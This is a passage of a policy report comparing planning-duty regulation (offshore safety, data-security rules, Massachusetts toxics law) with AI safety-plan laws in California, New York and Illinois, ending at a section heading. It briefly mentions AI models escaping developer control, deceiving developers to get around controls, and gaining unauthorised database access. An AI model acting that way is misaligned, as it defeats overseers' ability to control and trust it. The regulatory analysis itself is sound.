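Other differences are impossible to separate from the effects of the law. North Sea operators are mostly large companies with money to spend on engineers. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic was a small railway that had reduced speeds along the whole line from Farnham to Lac-Mégantic because its track was in such poor condition. Britain had also given offshore safety to a new regulator and had far fewer installations to oversee than the United States.

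The order of events also matters. Britain turned to safety cases after Piper Alpha discredited detailed rules and the inspections that went with them, while Canada turned to detailed rules because Lac-Mégantic had discredited plans that nobody had checked.

A regulator's resources may depend partly on how the law is designed. When a platform cannot start work until officials have read its safety case, a shortage of officials costs the operator money, so it has a reason to want the agency properly staffed. HSE can also charge the operator for the time its officials spend. By contrast, a railway's trains keep running when a transport department cancels an audit, so the railway loses nothing.

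## Data security programmes that gained specific requirements

Since 2003, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has required mortgage lenders, tax preparers and many other financial businesses to write a programme to protect customers' data. For 18 years it let them choose the safeguards. In 2021 it added specific measures such as encryption, most of which New York's financial regulator already required. The federal health department proposed a similar change for hospitals and health insurers in 2025, but had not adopted it by May 2026.

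### The Safeguards Rule before and after 2021

Suppose a mortgage broker kept the tax returns and bank statements of 20,000 applicants. Under the FTC's Safeguards Rule of 2003, the broker had to identify foreseeable risks to these records, including those from staff, computer systems and outside attackers. It had to choose safeguards that suited its size and the sensitivity of the data, test them regularly and fix any weaknesses. It also had to put at least one employee in charge and make its suppliers promise to protect the data. The rule did not mention encryption. According to the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2019), a proposal to amend the rule, the agency had kept it general so that businesses could adapt their programmes to their work and to new threats.

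The final amendments, in the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), told the broker much more about what to do.

| Subject | 2003 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | One or more employees | One "Qualified Individual", who reports to the board in writing at least once a year |
| Risk assessment | Required | Required in writing, with criteria for judging risks |
| Encryption | Business decides | All customer data, both in storage and when sent over outside networks |
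| Logging in | Business decides | Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code as well as a password |
| Testing | Regular, by any method | Continuous monitoring, or a simulated attack every year and a scan for known weaknesses every six months |
| Old data | Business decides | Deletion within two years of last use, with exceptions |

Businesses with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers don't have to write a risk assessment or follow the testing schedule, but they must still encrypt that data.

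The encryption and login requirements are prescriptive rules with an exception that the business controls. The business's Qualified Individual may approve another effective safeguard if encryption is infeasible, and may replace multi-factor authentication with something about as secure. The FTC can dispute these decisions later, much as California's inspectors can dispute a refinery's claim that a safer design is infeasible. But the FTC has no team that regularly visits mortgage brokers, so it will probably learn of a bad decision only after a breach.

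Industry groups warned that specific rules would soon be out of date. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, agreed that multi-factor authentication worked but thought it might not always be good practice. The FTC replied that it had required only that businesses check identity in more than one way, a principle unlikely to become obsolete soon. It did not ban codes sent by text message, but it did not explicitly approve them either, because approval would have let businesses use them without considering the risk.

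### Why the FTC stopped relying on plans alone

Cost was one reason. The FTC found that encryption had become cheaper and easier than ever and was built into much ordinary software, and that affordable login systems were widely available. It refused to require encryption of data while a program is using it, because too few businesses had adopted the technology. It therefore required roughly what careful businesses already did. This fits the earlier prediction that a rule based on common practice will help weaker firms catch up without making the best improve.

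The other reason the FTC gave was that it could not regularly examine each business, so its rule had to be clear enough to follow without any contact with the agency. Guidelines for banks did not generally require them to encrypt stored data, but bank examiners visit regularly and judge whether a bank's safeguards are adequate.

This fits the learning view poorly, because businesses did not send their programmes to the FTC and the rule did not require them to report breaches. In 2021 the agency said breach reports would help it identify new threats and proposed a separate reporting requirement, which it adopted in 2023. So for its first 18 years, the planning duty gave the FTC little information for comparing businesses.

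Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that almost 20 years of enforcement had informed the proposed changes (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2019). Through investigations, officials see what a programme looks like in practice, though mostly at businesses that have already had trouble.

The most important example was Equifax, a credit reporting company that was breached in 2017. The FTC alleged that Equifax had failed to encrypt data on 145 million people. Its automatic scanner did not cover the whole network, so it missed the weakness that attackers used for four months. Two people who reported to different executives shared responsibility for security. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted the amendments, argued that the new requirements would probably have prevented or limited the breach. But the FTC had brought a case against Equifax under the old rule,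 so the main advantage of the new one is that it specifies what companies must do before a breach.

Some support for stricter rules came from companies that already faced them. The Clearing House, a payments company owned by the largest commercial banks, told the FTC that big financial technology companies should have to meet requirements more like those for banks. The learning view predicts this kind of support.

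### The case for leaving the rule alone

Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson voted against the amendments. They argued that the FTC had no data showing that the old rule had failed or that the new measures would protect consumers better. Some of the cases behind the proposal involved companies the rule did not cover. They also thought it ironic to order a business to assess its own risks and then tell it which precautions to put first. Security staff might spend their time proving compliance instead of dealing with the most serious threats, and small businesses might find it harder to compete with large ones that could afford the cost.

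Their complaint about evidence is a good one. Even a commenter who generally supported the amendments doubted that they would have prevented the failures at Equifax. But the old rule did not require the breach reports that might have shown whether it was working, so demanding such data before any change would have kept the rule as it was indefinitely.

The point about risk assessments is weaker, because a mortgage broker doesn't need a study to know it should encrypt bank statements, and the amendments allow alternatives when encryption is infeasible. The worry about box-ticking also applies to planning duties, as American offshore operators showed by using template-based management systems.

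The FTC also refused to treat compliance with an outside framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as proof of compliance with its rule. Doing so would have required the FTC to keep checking that the framework was still adequate and that each business had really followed it. The FTC avoided the kind of legal protection that Krawiec criticises.

### New York wrote the measures first

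Much of the FTC's text came from a cybersecurity regulation issued in March 2017 by New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and state-chartered banks. It required companies to base their security programmes on their own risk assessments, but it also specified measures from the start, including a chief information security officer, encryption, yearly simulated attacks, and multi-factor authentication for people connecting from outside. Companies also had to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

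The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) noted that the FTC's proposal drew heavily on this regulation. Some clauses are almost identical, including the one that lets a senior security officer approve a substitute for multi-factor authentication. But the FTC had little evidence of how well the New York regulation worked. Phillips and Wilson objected that they had received no new information about its effects since 2019, when they first called the proposal premature.

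New York did revise its own rule after some experience with it. The department examines the companies it licenses and receives their incident reports, and it will also house the office overseeing New York's AI law. In December 2021 it warned the companies that weak multi-factor authentication was the gap attackers most often exploited at financial companies. In November 2023 it extended its requirement for multi-factor authentication from people connecting from outside to nearly everyone who uses a company's systems. It also stopped companies from substituting other safeguards for encryption when they send data over outside networks.

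This sequence is good evidence that a regulator can learn from experience, although the order of events does not prove that incident reports caused the change. It is weaker evidence that planning duties produce standards, because the department started with a specific measure and extended it after seeing where companies were still vulnerable. That process is closer to what Schuett and colleagues describe in American nuclear regulation.

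### An order too vague to enforce

A general duty can also fail in court, as the FTC found in its case against LabMD, a medical testing company in Georgia. A file-sharing program on an office computer had exposed information on about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC used its general power to stop unfair business practices to order LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. According to National Law Review, the order required a risk assessment, reasonable safeguards, oversight of vendors, and changes in response to testing. The Safeguards Rule of 2003 had almost the same elements.

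In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the FTC's data security order against LabMD. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice. But the order did not tell the company to stop doing anything in particular. It required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*).

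Suppose the FTC tries to punish LabMD for disobeying such an order. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme would have stopped employees from installing unauthorised software, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order does not settle the question, so the judge would have to invent the requirement and, in the same case, decide whether to punish LabMD for breaking it. The court indicated that an order to make such installations impossible would have been specific enough.

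Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific in its Data-Security Orders* read the ruling as requiring the FTC to spell out what companies must do. In January 2020, Smith wrote that the FTC had made its orders more specific, partly because of LabMD, and gave encryption and employee training as examples. The FTC had already asked the public in 2016 about adding specific requirements to the Safeguards Rule, so the ruling did not start that change.

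The case also suggests a difficulty for laws that require AI developers to follow their own plans, since a court would have to enforce the plan's wording. xAI's promise that a model would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions would be fairly easy to enforce. Its later promise to apply criteria for acceptable risk gave no numbers, so it could raise the same problem as the LabMD order. The comparison is only suggestive, because LabMD concerned orders written by the FTC and binds federal courts in only three states.

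### "Addressable" measures in health care

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, the main federal health privacy law, also dates from 2003. It requires hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their contractors to analyse the risks to patients' electronic records. It lists security measures and labels each one "required" or "addressable".

Encryption is "addressable", which means a clinic must consider whether encrypting its laptops is reasonable and appropriate, given its risks and resources. If so, it must encrypt them. If not, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. The clinic still makes the decision itself, as a refinery does under the federal chemical rules.

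On 6 January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to end the distinction and make all the measures mandatory, with "specific, limited exceptions", according to National Law Review. The law firm McCarter & English reports that HHS cited "alarming" increases in breaches and a growing number of cyberattacks. HHS also cited common failures its investigators had found and court decisions that affected enforcement. In one of those decisions, the Fifth Circuit in 2021 threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which had lost unencrypted devices. The court reasoned partly that the rule required only "a mechanism" for encryption, and the hospital had one.

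Health care organisations have had to report breaches to HHS since 2009, so it had better information than the FTC. That makes its proposal fairly good evidence for the learning view. Officials saw how organisations used their discretion, found repeated failures and proposed to remove much of that discretion. But they took almost 22 years to make the proposal, so good information does not guarantee quick action.

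The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) argued that the proposal might go too far by requiring encryption in practically every case. Two weeks after HHS published it, President Trump ordered a freeze on new regulations, which left the proposal's future unclear, according to National Law Review. In May 2026, HHS still described the change as a proposal, and the existing rule remained in effect.

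### How long each change took

| Regime | Programme required from | Specific measures | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule | May 2003 | Adopted December 2021 | About 18½ years |
| New York financial regulation | March 2017 | Some from the start, stricter ones adopted November 2023 | None for the first measures, 6 years and 8 months for the stricter ones |
| Health Security Rule | 2003 | Nearly all made mandatory in a January 2025 proposal | Almost 22 years to the proposal, not adopted by May 2026 |

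Amending the rule took the FTC more than five of the 18½ years, from its first request for comments to the final text. Companies then had a year to comply with the main additions, but the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2022) postponed some of these shortly before the deadline.

None of the three agencies needed a new law to act, yet neither the FTC nor HHS was quick to use its power to write standards. The FTC's change has at least lasted longer than EPA's safer-technology rules. The FTC proposed the amendments under the first Trump administration and adopted them under the Biden administration, and the Safeguards Rule was still in the online federal code (eCFR, *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*) in August 2026.

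### Whether AI safety plans could harden in the same way

These cases offer some hope that AI safety plans will lead to standards, because two agencies imposed specific measures on a varied and fast-changing industry while leaving businesses some flexibility. But these measures were unusually easy to require. Almost all security experts recommended encryption, and many businesses already used it. An inspector can also check fairly easily whether a laptop is encrypted or a login system requires a second proof of identity.

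The knowledge behind these measures also came largely from outside the regulated businesses. Mortgage brokers, for example, use encryption that others developed. AI developers, however, hold much of the expertise in AI safeguards themselves. Confirming that a chatbot has a filter also reveals little about how well the filter works, just as confirming that Equifax owned a scanner would not have revealed that the scanner missed part of its network.

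Even the stricter data security rules do not specify how much risk of a breach may remain. They require measures that experts expect to reduce that risk. An AI regulator that followed their example could require a tested filter and still not have decided how safe a model must be.

The closest match in AI is the theft of models. A developer has to protect the files containing a model's learned parameters, or weights, from outsiders and careless employees. Encryption and strong login checks help here too, so a regulator could adapt much of New York's text without waiting for better tests of model behaviour. Such a rule would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but would not limit what the developer or its customers could do with it.

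## State toxic-chemical planning laws that set no limits

Since the early 1990s, the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 has required factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less. Factories do not have to act on what they find, and the law still puts no limit on how much of a chemical they may use. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, counts 14 American states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s.

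### What a factory has to do

Suppose a factory with 50 workers cleans grease off metal parts with 12,000 pounds a year of trichloroethylene, a solvent that can cause cancer. The act covers the factory because it has at least ten full-time workers and uses more than 10,000 pounds of the solvent a year.

Every year the factory must report how much of the solvent it used and how much became waste. The act counts waste before any treatment, so the factory can lower the waste figure only by wasting less solvent, not by fitting a better filter to its chimney.

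Every second year the factory must also write or update a plan. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 11*, the plan must evaluate the technologies, procedures and training that might reduce the use of each listed chemical. It must name the changes the factory intends to make, with their costs, expected savings and schedule. Six months before the plan is due, managers must tell all employees about it and ask for suggestions.

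A state-certified planner, who can be an outside consultant or a factory employee, must confirm that the plan meets official criteria. In mid-2023 the state had 101 active planners, 46 of whom could approve plans only at their own workplace, according to the Office of Technical Assistance and Technology's *Annual Report of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). An employee who certifies his employer's plan has at least as much reason to be lenient as an auditor paid by the employer.

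The plan stays at the factory, where state officials may ask to read it, and the state receives only a summary. Coglianese and Lazer note that the public cannot see the plans and that companies don't have to follow them. But MassDEP, the state's environmental department, publishes the yearly figures for every year from 1990 to 2023, except for trade secrets.

If the factory's engineers find that a water-based cleaning system would cost $200,000 and save $15,000 a year, managers can decide against it, and the factory still complies with the act once the planner certifies the analysis. In fiscal 2023, officials inspected 60 of the companies covered by the act and issued 35 notices of noncompliance and one penalty notice. All concerned reporting or planning duties, since using too much of a chemical is not an offence under the act.

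Coglianese and Lazer thought a law like this could work when safety measures pay for themselves. The Office of Technical Assistance and Technology similarly describes the plans as a way to reveal savings that lead to "voluntary reductions". But the act gives the factory no reason to buy the $200,000 system if the benefit goes mainly to its workers and neighbours.

### The ban that campaigners traded away

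The act could have been much stricter. *At the source* (Ellenbecker and Geiser, 2011) traces it to 1979, when chemicals were found in Woburn's drinking water, leading to investigations that closed water supplies in about forty Massachusetts communities. In 1983, unions and community groups won a law that gave people information about the chemicals around them. Campaigners then wanted to move from a "right to know" to a "right to act".

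A bill introduced in 1987 died in committee. The 1988 version, which would have allowed the state to ban hazardous chemicals, passed the House but died in the Senate. The state's main business association then took the threat seriously and wrote its own bill. The campaigners, led by a group called MassPIRG, could also bypass the legislature. In 1986 they had won a ballot initiative that set standards for cleaning up hazardous waste, and they openly discussed trying the same with toxic chemicals.

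The Speaker of the House had the two sides negotiate. From January 1989, three MassPIRG representatives and two university people met a business team that included Polaroid and Exxon. The business side said a power to ban chemicals would drive companies out of the state. The negotiators broke the deadlock by requiring companies to make plans but letting them decide whether to carry them out. Geiser, who later directed the research institute that the act created, was convinced that companies would find changes that made technical and economic sense through planning. The legislature passed the act unanimously that July.

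Here a planning duty directly replaced a proposed power to set limits, as the substitution view predicts. It is harder to say how much the campaigners gave up. The Senate had already let the stricter bill die once, the state was entering a recession, and officials with the power to ban chemicals might never have used it. But voters had backed MassPIRG before and might have done so again.

### The standards the state may set

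The act did allow one kind of binding limit. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 15*, the state may set a performance standard for a group of similar production processes. Suppose most of the state's metal-parts factories waste 2 pounds of solvent for every 1,000 parts they clean, while similar factories elsewhere use proven technology and waste only 1 pound. MassDEP could require all large users in the group to cut their waste to 1 pound within three years.

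Since 2006, however, a council of state agencies has had to put the chemical on a list of higher-hazard substances before MassDEP can set a standard. The council then has four years to name the group of users as a priority. MassDEP must also ask the council for authority, which the council may grant only if plants in the group have fallen significantly behind others. Even then, a factory has to comply only as far as is "economically feasible", and it can keep on site its justification for falling short. It is unclear whether the state has ever set a standard this way.

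Lack of information can hardly explain the absence of limits. To limit waste per unit of product, a regulator would need to know how much waste each plant generates relative to its output, and Massachusetts had been collecting data for this purpose since 1990. But a standard based on these data would only have made weaker plants catch up, much as the first Salmonella limits did, and would not have established how much solvent is safe.

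### The 2006 amendments

In 1998, a state task force recommended concentrating on the most hazardous chemicals, rewarding companies that did more than the law required, and letting plans cover a wider range of environmental problems. Legislators adopted many of its ideas eight years later.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Amending the Toxics Use Reduction Act* created the list of higher-hazard substances. A factory must report and plan for a substance on this list if it uses 1,000 pounds a year, instead of the usual 10,000 or 25,000. If trichloroethylene is on the list, a factory that uses 3,000 pounds a year has to write a plan, but it may keep using that amount. Factories' plans also had little influence on what went on the list. The first entries were chemicals that EPA had identified as toxic, long-lasting and likely to build up in living things, and the council was then to consider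 chemicals that a board of scientific advisers rated as more hazardous.

The same amendments relaxed the duty to plan. After one plan and two updates, a factory may spend every other planning year on saving water, electricity or other resources instead. It can also replace the plans with an environmental management system, a set of company procedures for handling environmental problems in general, provided the system covers its listed chemicals. A fourth study of the same cleaning process may find little new, so the change is understandable. But Massachusetts extended its planning duty to more factories and made it easier for experienced ones without requiring either group to use less of the toxic chemicals.

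Legislators also tried to go beyond the act. A 2009 bill, *House Docket, No. 3093*, would have amended it to promote safer alternatives and funded the work with a new fee. A bill from a later session contained the same fee, which suggests that the first bill had failed. *An Act for a Healthier Mass*, a Senate bill, would have helped businesses replace "priority toxics" and described its strategy as building on the 1989 act.

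Massachusetts has banned some uses of chemicals, but not through its planning law. The law firm Keller and Heckman reports that in December 2010 the state's Public Health Council banned children's reusable food and drink containers that contain BPA, a chemical used in plastics. That rule concerned what children might swallow, and there is little sign that factories' plans contributed to it. For trichloroethylene, the act's research institute launched a voluntary "Drive to Zero" campaign in fiscal 2023, which put factories in touch with laboratory experts on safer solvents.

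### Whether the plans reduced pollution

Bennear compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and found that those subject to planning rules cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did, even though the rules set no limits. These plants were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source.

The figures from Massachusetts alone are harder to interpret. Large users handled 1.22 billion pounds of listed chemicals in 1990 and 1.2 billion in 2003, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, but the state had added chemicals to the list and most companies had raised production. Use adjusted for production fell by 62% between 2007 and 2021 among the industries and chemicals that the act covered throughout. Some of that fall might have happened without the act.

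A planning law can therefore reduce harm without leading to a standard. Its success may even make a standard less likely, because legislators who see pollution falling have less reason to confront industry.

### Why limits did not follow

One explanation is that the people who wrote the act wanted an alternative to limits. Gray (1993), a Harvard toxicologist, quotes a 1991 article in which Geiser himself wrote that such laws "bypass debates over acceptable levels of toxicity". He reasoned that companies should reduce or eliminate every toxic chemical, so officials did not need to decide how much of each was safe. This avoids years of argument over each chemical, but officials never practise making the judgment a limit requires. Under the act, planners check that a plan meets the criteria and MassDEP checks that it exists, but neither has to decide whether a factory is still using too much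 of a chemical.

This explanation fits the 1989 negotiations well but is incomplete. The legislature also ordered the new institute to study possible restrictions on chemicals. Rossi and Geiser (1993), in *Toxic Chemical Management in Massachusetts*, say the act's drafters recognised that other policies might be necessary. At least some of them saw planning as a first step.

Another possibility is that Massachusetts had less need for new limits because other laws already set them. The factory in the example may need a permit that restricts what it releases into the air, and federal rules limit its workers' exposure to many chemicals. The 1989 act explicitly preserves the state's power to limit emissions and discharges. This probably made it easier for legislators to accept voluntary plans. But the campaigners wanted to limit the use of chemicals inside factories, which those other laws mostly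 did not restrict. Frontier developers face far fewer binding limits, so to the extent that this explanation is right, Massachusetts is a poor guide to AI.

Demand for limits may also have faded. Ellenbecker and Geiser stress how unusual the late 1980s were, with a frightened public, talented campaigners and, at first, a booming economy. The negotiators thought the programme would need $4.5 million to $5 million a year. In fiscal 2023 it collected $2.7 million in annual fees, and the gap is much larger after adjusting for more than thirty years of inflation. By then, the number of factories covered had fallen from about 600 to 432.

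Still, advocacy groups criticised the programme's slow progress in the mid-1990s, and the later bills show that some legislators wanted stricter rules. But outside trade groups repeatedly tried to weaken or end the act, and the national chemical industry association campaigned to stop other states from copying it. Oregon and New Jersey passed similar laws anyway, though Ellenbecker and Geiser, who both worked at the act's institute, say that no other state funded its programme as well.

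The 1989 bargain seems to explain the most, since it removed the power to ban chemicals and left only a slow route to limits, with many exceptions. Weak demand explains why nobody succeeded in reopening the bargain. The learning view is consistent with this history if regulators need both the information and a practical way to use it. The stronger claim that good information eventually produces standards by itself is hard to reconcile with more than thirty years of Massachusetts data.

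### What a list of disasters leaves out

A worker who breathes solvent for years may develop cancer long after leaving the factory, and a doctor can rarely prove what caused it. No single disaster exposes the weakness of the factory's plan and leads to an inquiry like Lord Cullen's into Piper Alpha, so the government never has to respond to an inquiry's recommendation for a limit.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a survey. Suppose 100 industries have planning duties. Ten suffer a famous disaster, and eight of those then get binding limits. Five of the other 90 also get them. Someone who studied only the ten industries with disasters would conclude that planning duties lead to binding limits 80% of the time, when the true figure is 13%.

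Massachusetts is one of the more visible cases without a disaster because its programme won an award from Harvard's Kennedy School and has a research institute to record its history. Planning laws with less money and no such institute are even easier to overlook, though they may have gone just as long without producing a limit.

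## AI safety plans under the laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets each of them decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2026, New York and Illinois adopted laws modelled on it. New York created an office with some power to write rules, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but none of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be. California's legislature had passed a bill in 2024 that would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, which the state replaced with a requirement that developers write safety plans.

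### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have to write a safety plan.

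The plan must deal with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

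A developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law requires only a description. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

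The developer must review its plan at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official approves the original plan or the change. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details.

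Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for a penalty under these provisions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

### A plan with a lax threshold

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue tests its models on 200 restricted questions about making biological weapons. Suppose its plan also says it will hold back a model only if it gives useful answers to more than 100 of them. That threshold of 1 in 2 is ten times as high as the 1 in 20 that xAI chose in 2025.

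| What the developer does | What the attorney general can do under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Sets the threshold at 100 questions | Nothing |
| Releases a model that answers 90 | Nothing, because the developer followed its plan |
| Releases a model that answers 110 | Seek up to $1 million for breaking the plan |
| Reports a score of 90 when the true score is 110 | Seek up to $1 million for a false statement, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith |
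| Raises the threshold to 120, then releases the model that answers 110 | Nothing, if the developer publishes the new plan and a justification in time |
| Leaves thresholds out of the plan | Seek up to $1 million for an incomplete plan |

In the fifth row, the developer releases the same model as in the third row but avoids the penalty by rewriting its plan first. The law does not define a good justification.

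The ban on misleading statements might let the attorney general indirectly challenge the threshold. If the developer told the public that a model answering 90 questions posed no serious biological risk, a court might have to decide whether that claim was reasonable. A careful developer could avoid this by publishing the score and saying little about what it means.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made a broader version of this criticism in November 2025, arguing that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal law. It wrote that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. That may go slightly too far, because the law defines a plan as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the attorney general could argue that a page announcing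 that the company does nothing is not a plan. But ARI is right about the developer in the example, which does have a protocol, though a weak one.

ARI also points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. If the company promises to do so in its own plan, it must keep that promise, at least until it changes the plan.

The attorney general would also have to find out that the true score was 110. SB 53 requires no audit, so ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law does protect some whistleblowers by forbidding developers to punish employees responsible for managing these risks who tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger.

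### What California's officials can learn

Large developers send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

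Officials could learn from the summaries about risks that the public cannot see, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. But developers don't have to use a common test or form, so their summaries are hard to compare. SB 53 itself gives OES no power to inspect a developer or demand its test results.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident also covers few near misses. If a model broke into another company's database during a test and copied customer records, but nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was catastrophic, or if the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Shortly before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some of these categories to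 cases of actual harm. Regulators in other fields have learned a lot from near misses, such as the gas leaks that Norway's offshore regulator tracks.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Trust but Verify*, is the most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53. They note that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and describe its purpose as producing evidence for later policies, which is almost exactly the learning view. They also expect the choices California makes now, such as how much detail plans must contain, to shape how it manages AI risks for years. Someone who holds the substitution view would agree, but would worry that weak early practices may last as long as good ones.

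Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the "trust but verify" approach lets government bodies check companies' claims about risk. SB 53 mostly trusts those claims and provides for very little verification.

The study lists its authors' affiliations, including jobs they took after finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the authors, had co-led the group whose 2025 report to Newsom proposed the approach. He has since moved from Carnegie to Anthropic, an AI developer that supported SB 53. Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, is now at OpenAI. Two other authors went to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, and Michael Chen went from Oxford to OES. The rest are at Carnegie, universities and research groups such as GovAI and Transluce. Some authors had a stake in the approach they were assessing, though these moves don't show that anyone slanted the findings. Chen's move is also modestly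 good news for staffing at OES, which now employs someone who has studied in detail how to carry out the law.

Little else is visible so far about how the law is working. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't see whether OES questions what companies send it. The attorney general can investigate without announcing it. The first official reports are due by or from 1 January 2027. OES will publish figures on incidents and the attorney general on whistleblower reports, but both must combine the cases and remove identifying details. If only two or three incidents occur in a year, legislators may learn almost nothing from the OES report about which safeguards failed.

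The Department of Technology must also advise the legislature each year on updating the law. Its mandate covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It could recommend that more companies write plans, but the law does not direct it to consider whether the plans are strict enough or to propose a safety standard.

SB 53 also prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California's refinery rule took its central idea from an ordinance that Contra Costa County had enforced for 19 years. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can't try a similar ordinance for AI.

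### New York's office

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53, including the size of company it covers, the ten subjects and the definition of an incident. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject and must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

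New York's law differs most in creating an office within the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the state's data security rules. Developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares, so it may avoid the shortage of inspectors that left Canada's railway plans mostly unaudited. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend any change to the law, not only new definitions.

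New York's RAISE Act bars a developer from building, releasing or operating a frontier model unless it files a statement with the state's oversight office and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. British officials can refuse to accept an oil platform's safety case if it leaves out a practicable safeguard, but the Act gives New York's office no comparable ground for refusing a developer.

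Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking power "broad" and suggests that the department may take a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity. The act's text supports this view as far as collecting information is concerned, because the office may write rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could probably require every developer to report results on the same biology test, so officials could compare the company that allows 100 dangerous answers with its competitors.

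The office would have more trouble setting a maximum score. Its rules must implement the act, which does not specify how safe a model must be. A developer could make much the same argument as Supreme Beef, which defeated the Salmonella limit because the agency's statute did not authorise it. The office might reply that the act mentions safety as a purpose, but the act does so when authorising reports. The RAISE Act therefore equips officials to learn more than SB 53 does, but the power to set limits based on what they learn probably remains with the legislature.

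### Illinois's auditors

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and most of it also takes effect in January 2027. Developers must publish a safety plan and report incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the act borrows many core duties from California and New York.

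Illinois adds a requirement that, from 1 January 2028, each large developer hire an independent auditor every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the attorney general and the emergency agency.

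In the earlier example, an auditor could discover that the model had answered 110 questions, but the threshold would remain 100. The audit is therefore a form of verification, not a substantive standard. It is unclear how far the emergency agency may add its own rules.

Audits could still help regulators learn. An auditor who sees the full evidence at several companies will know more about how they differ than an official who reads only their published plans. Some of that knowledge will reach the state through the audit reports, though redactions may remove the most useful parts.

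Illinois legislators amended the audit requirement before passing it. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments delayed its start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. They also clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the emergency agency raised concerns. Illinois kept the requirement, whereas California had dropped its own the year before.

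### California's laws on auditors

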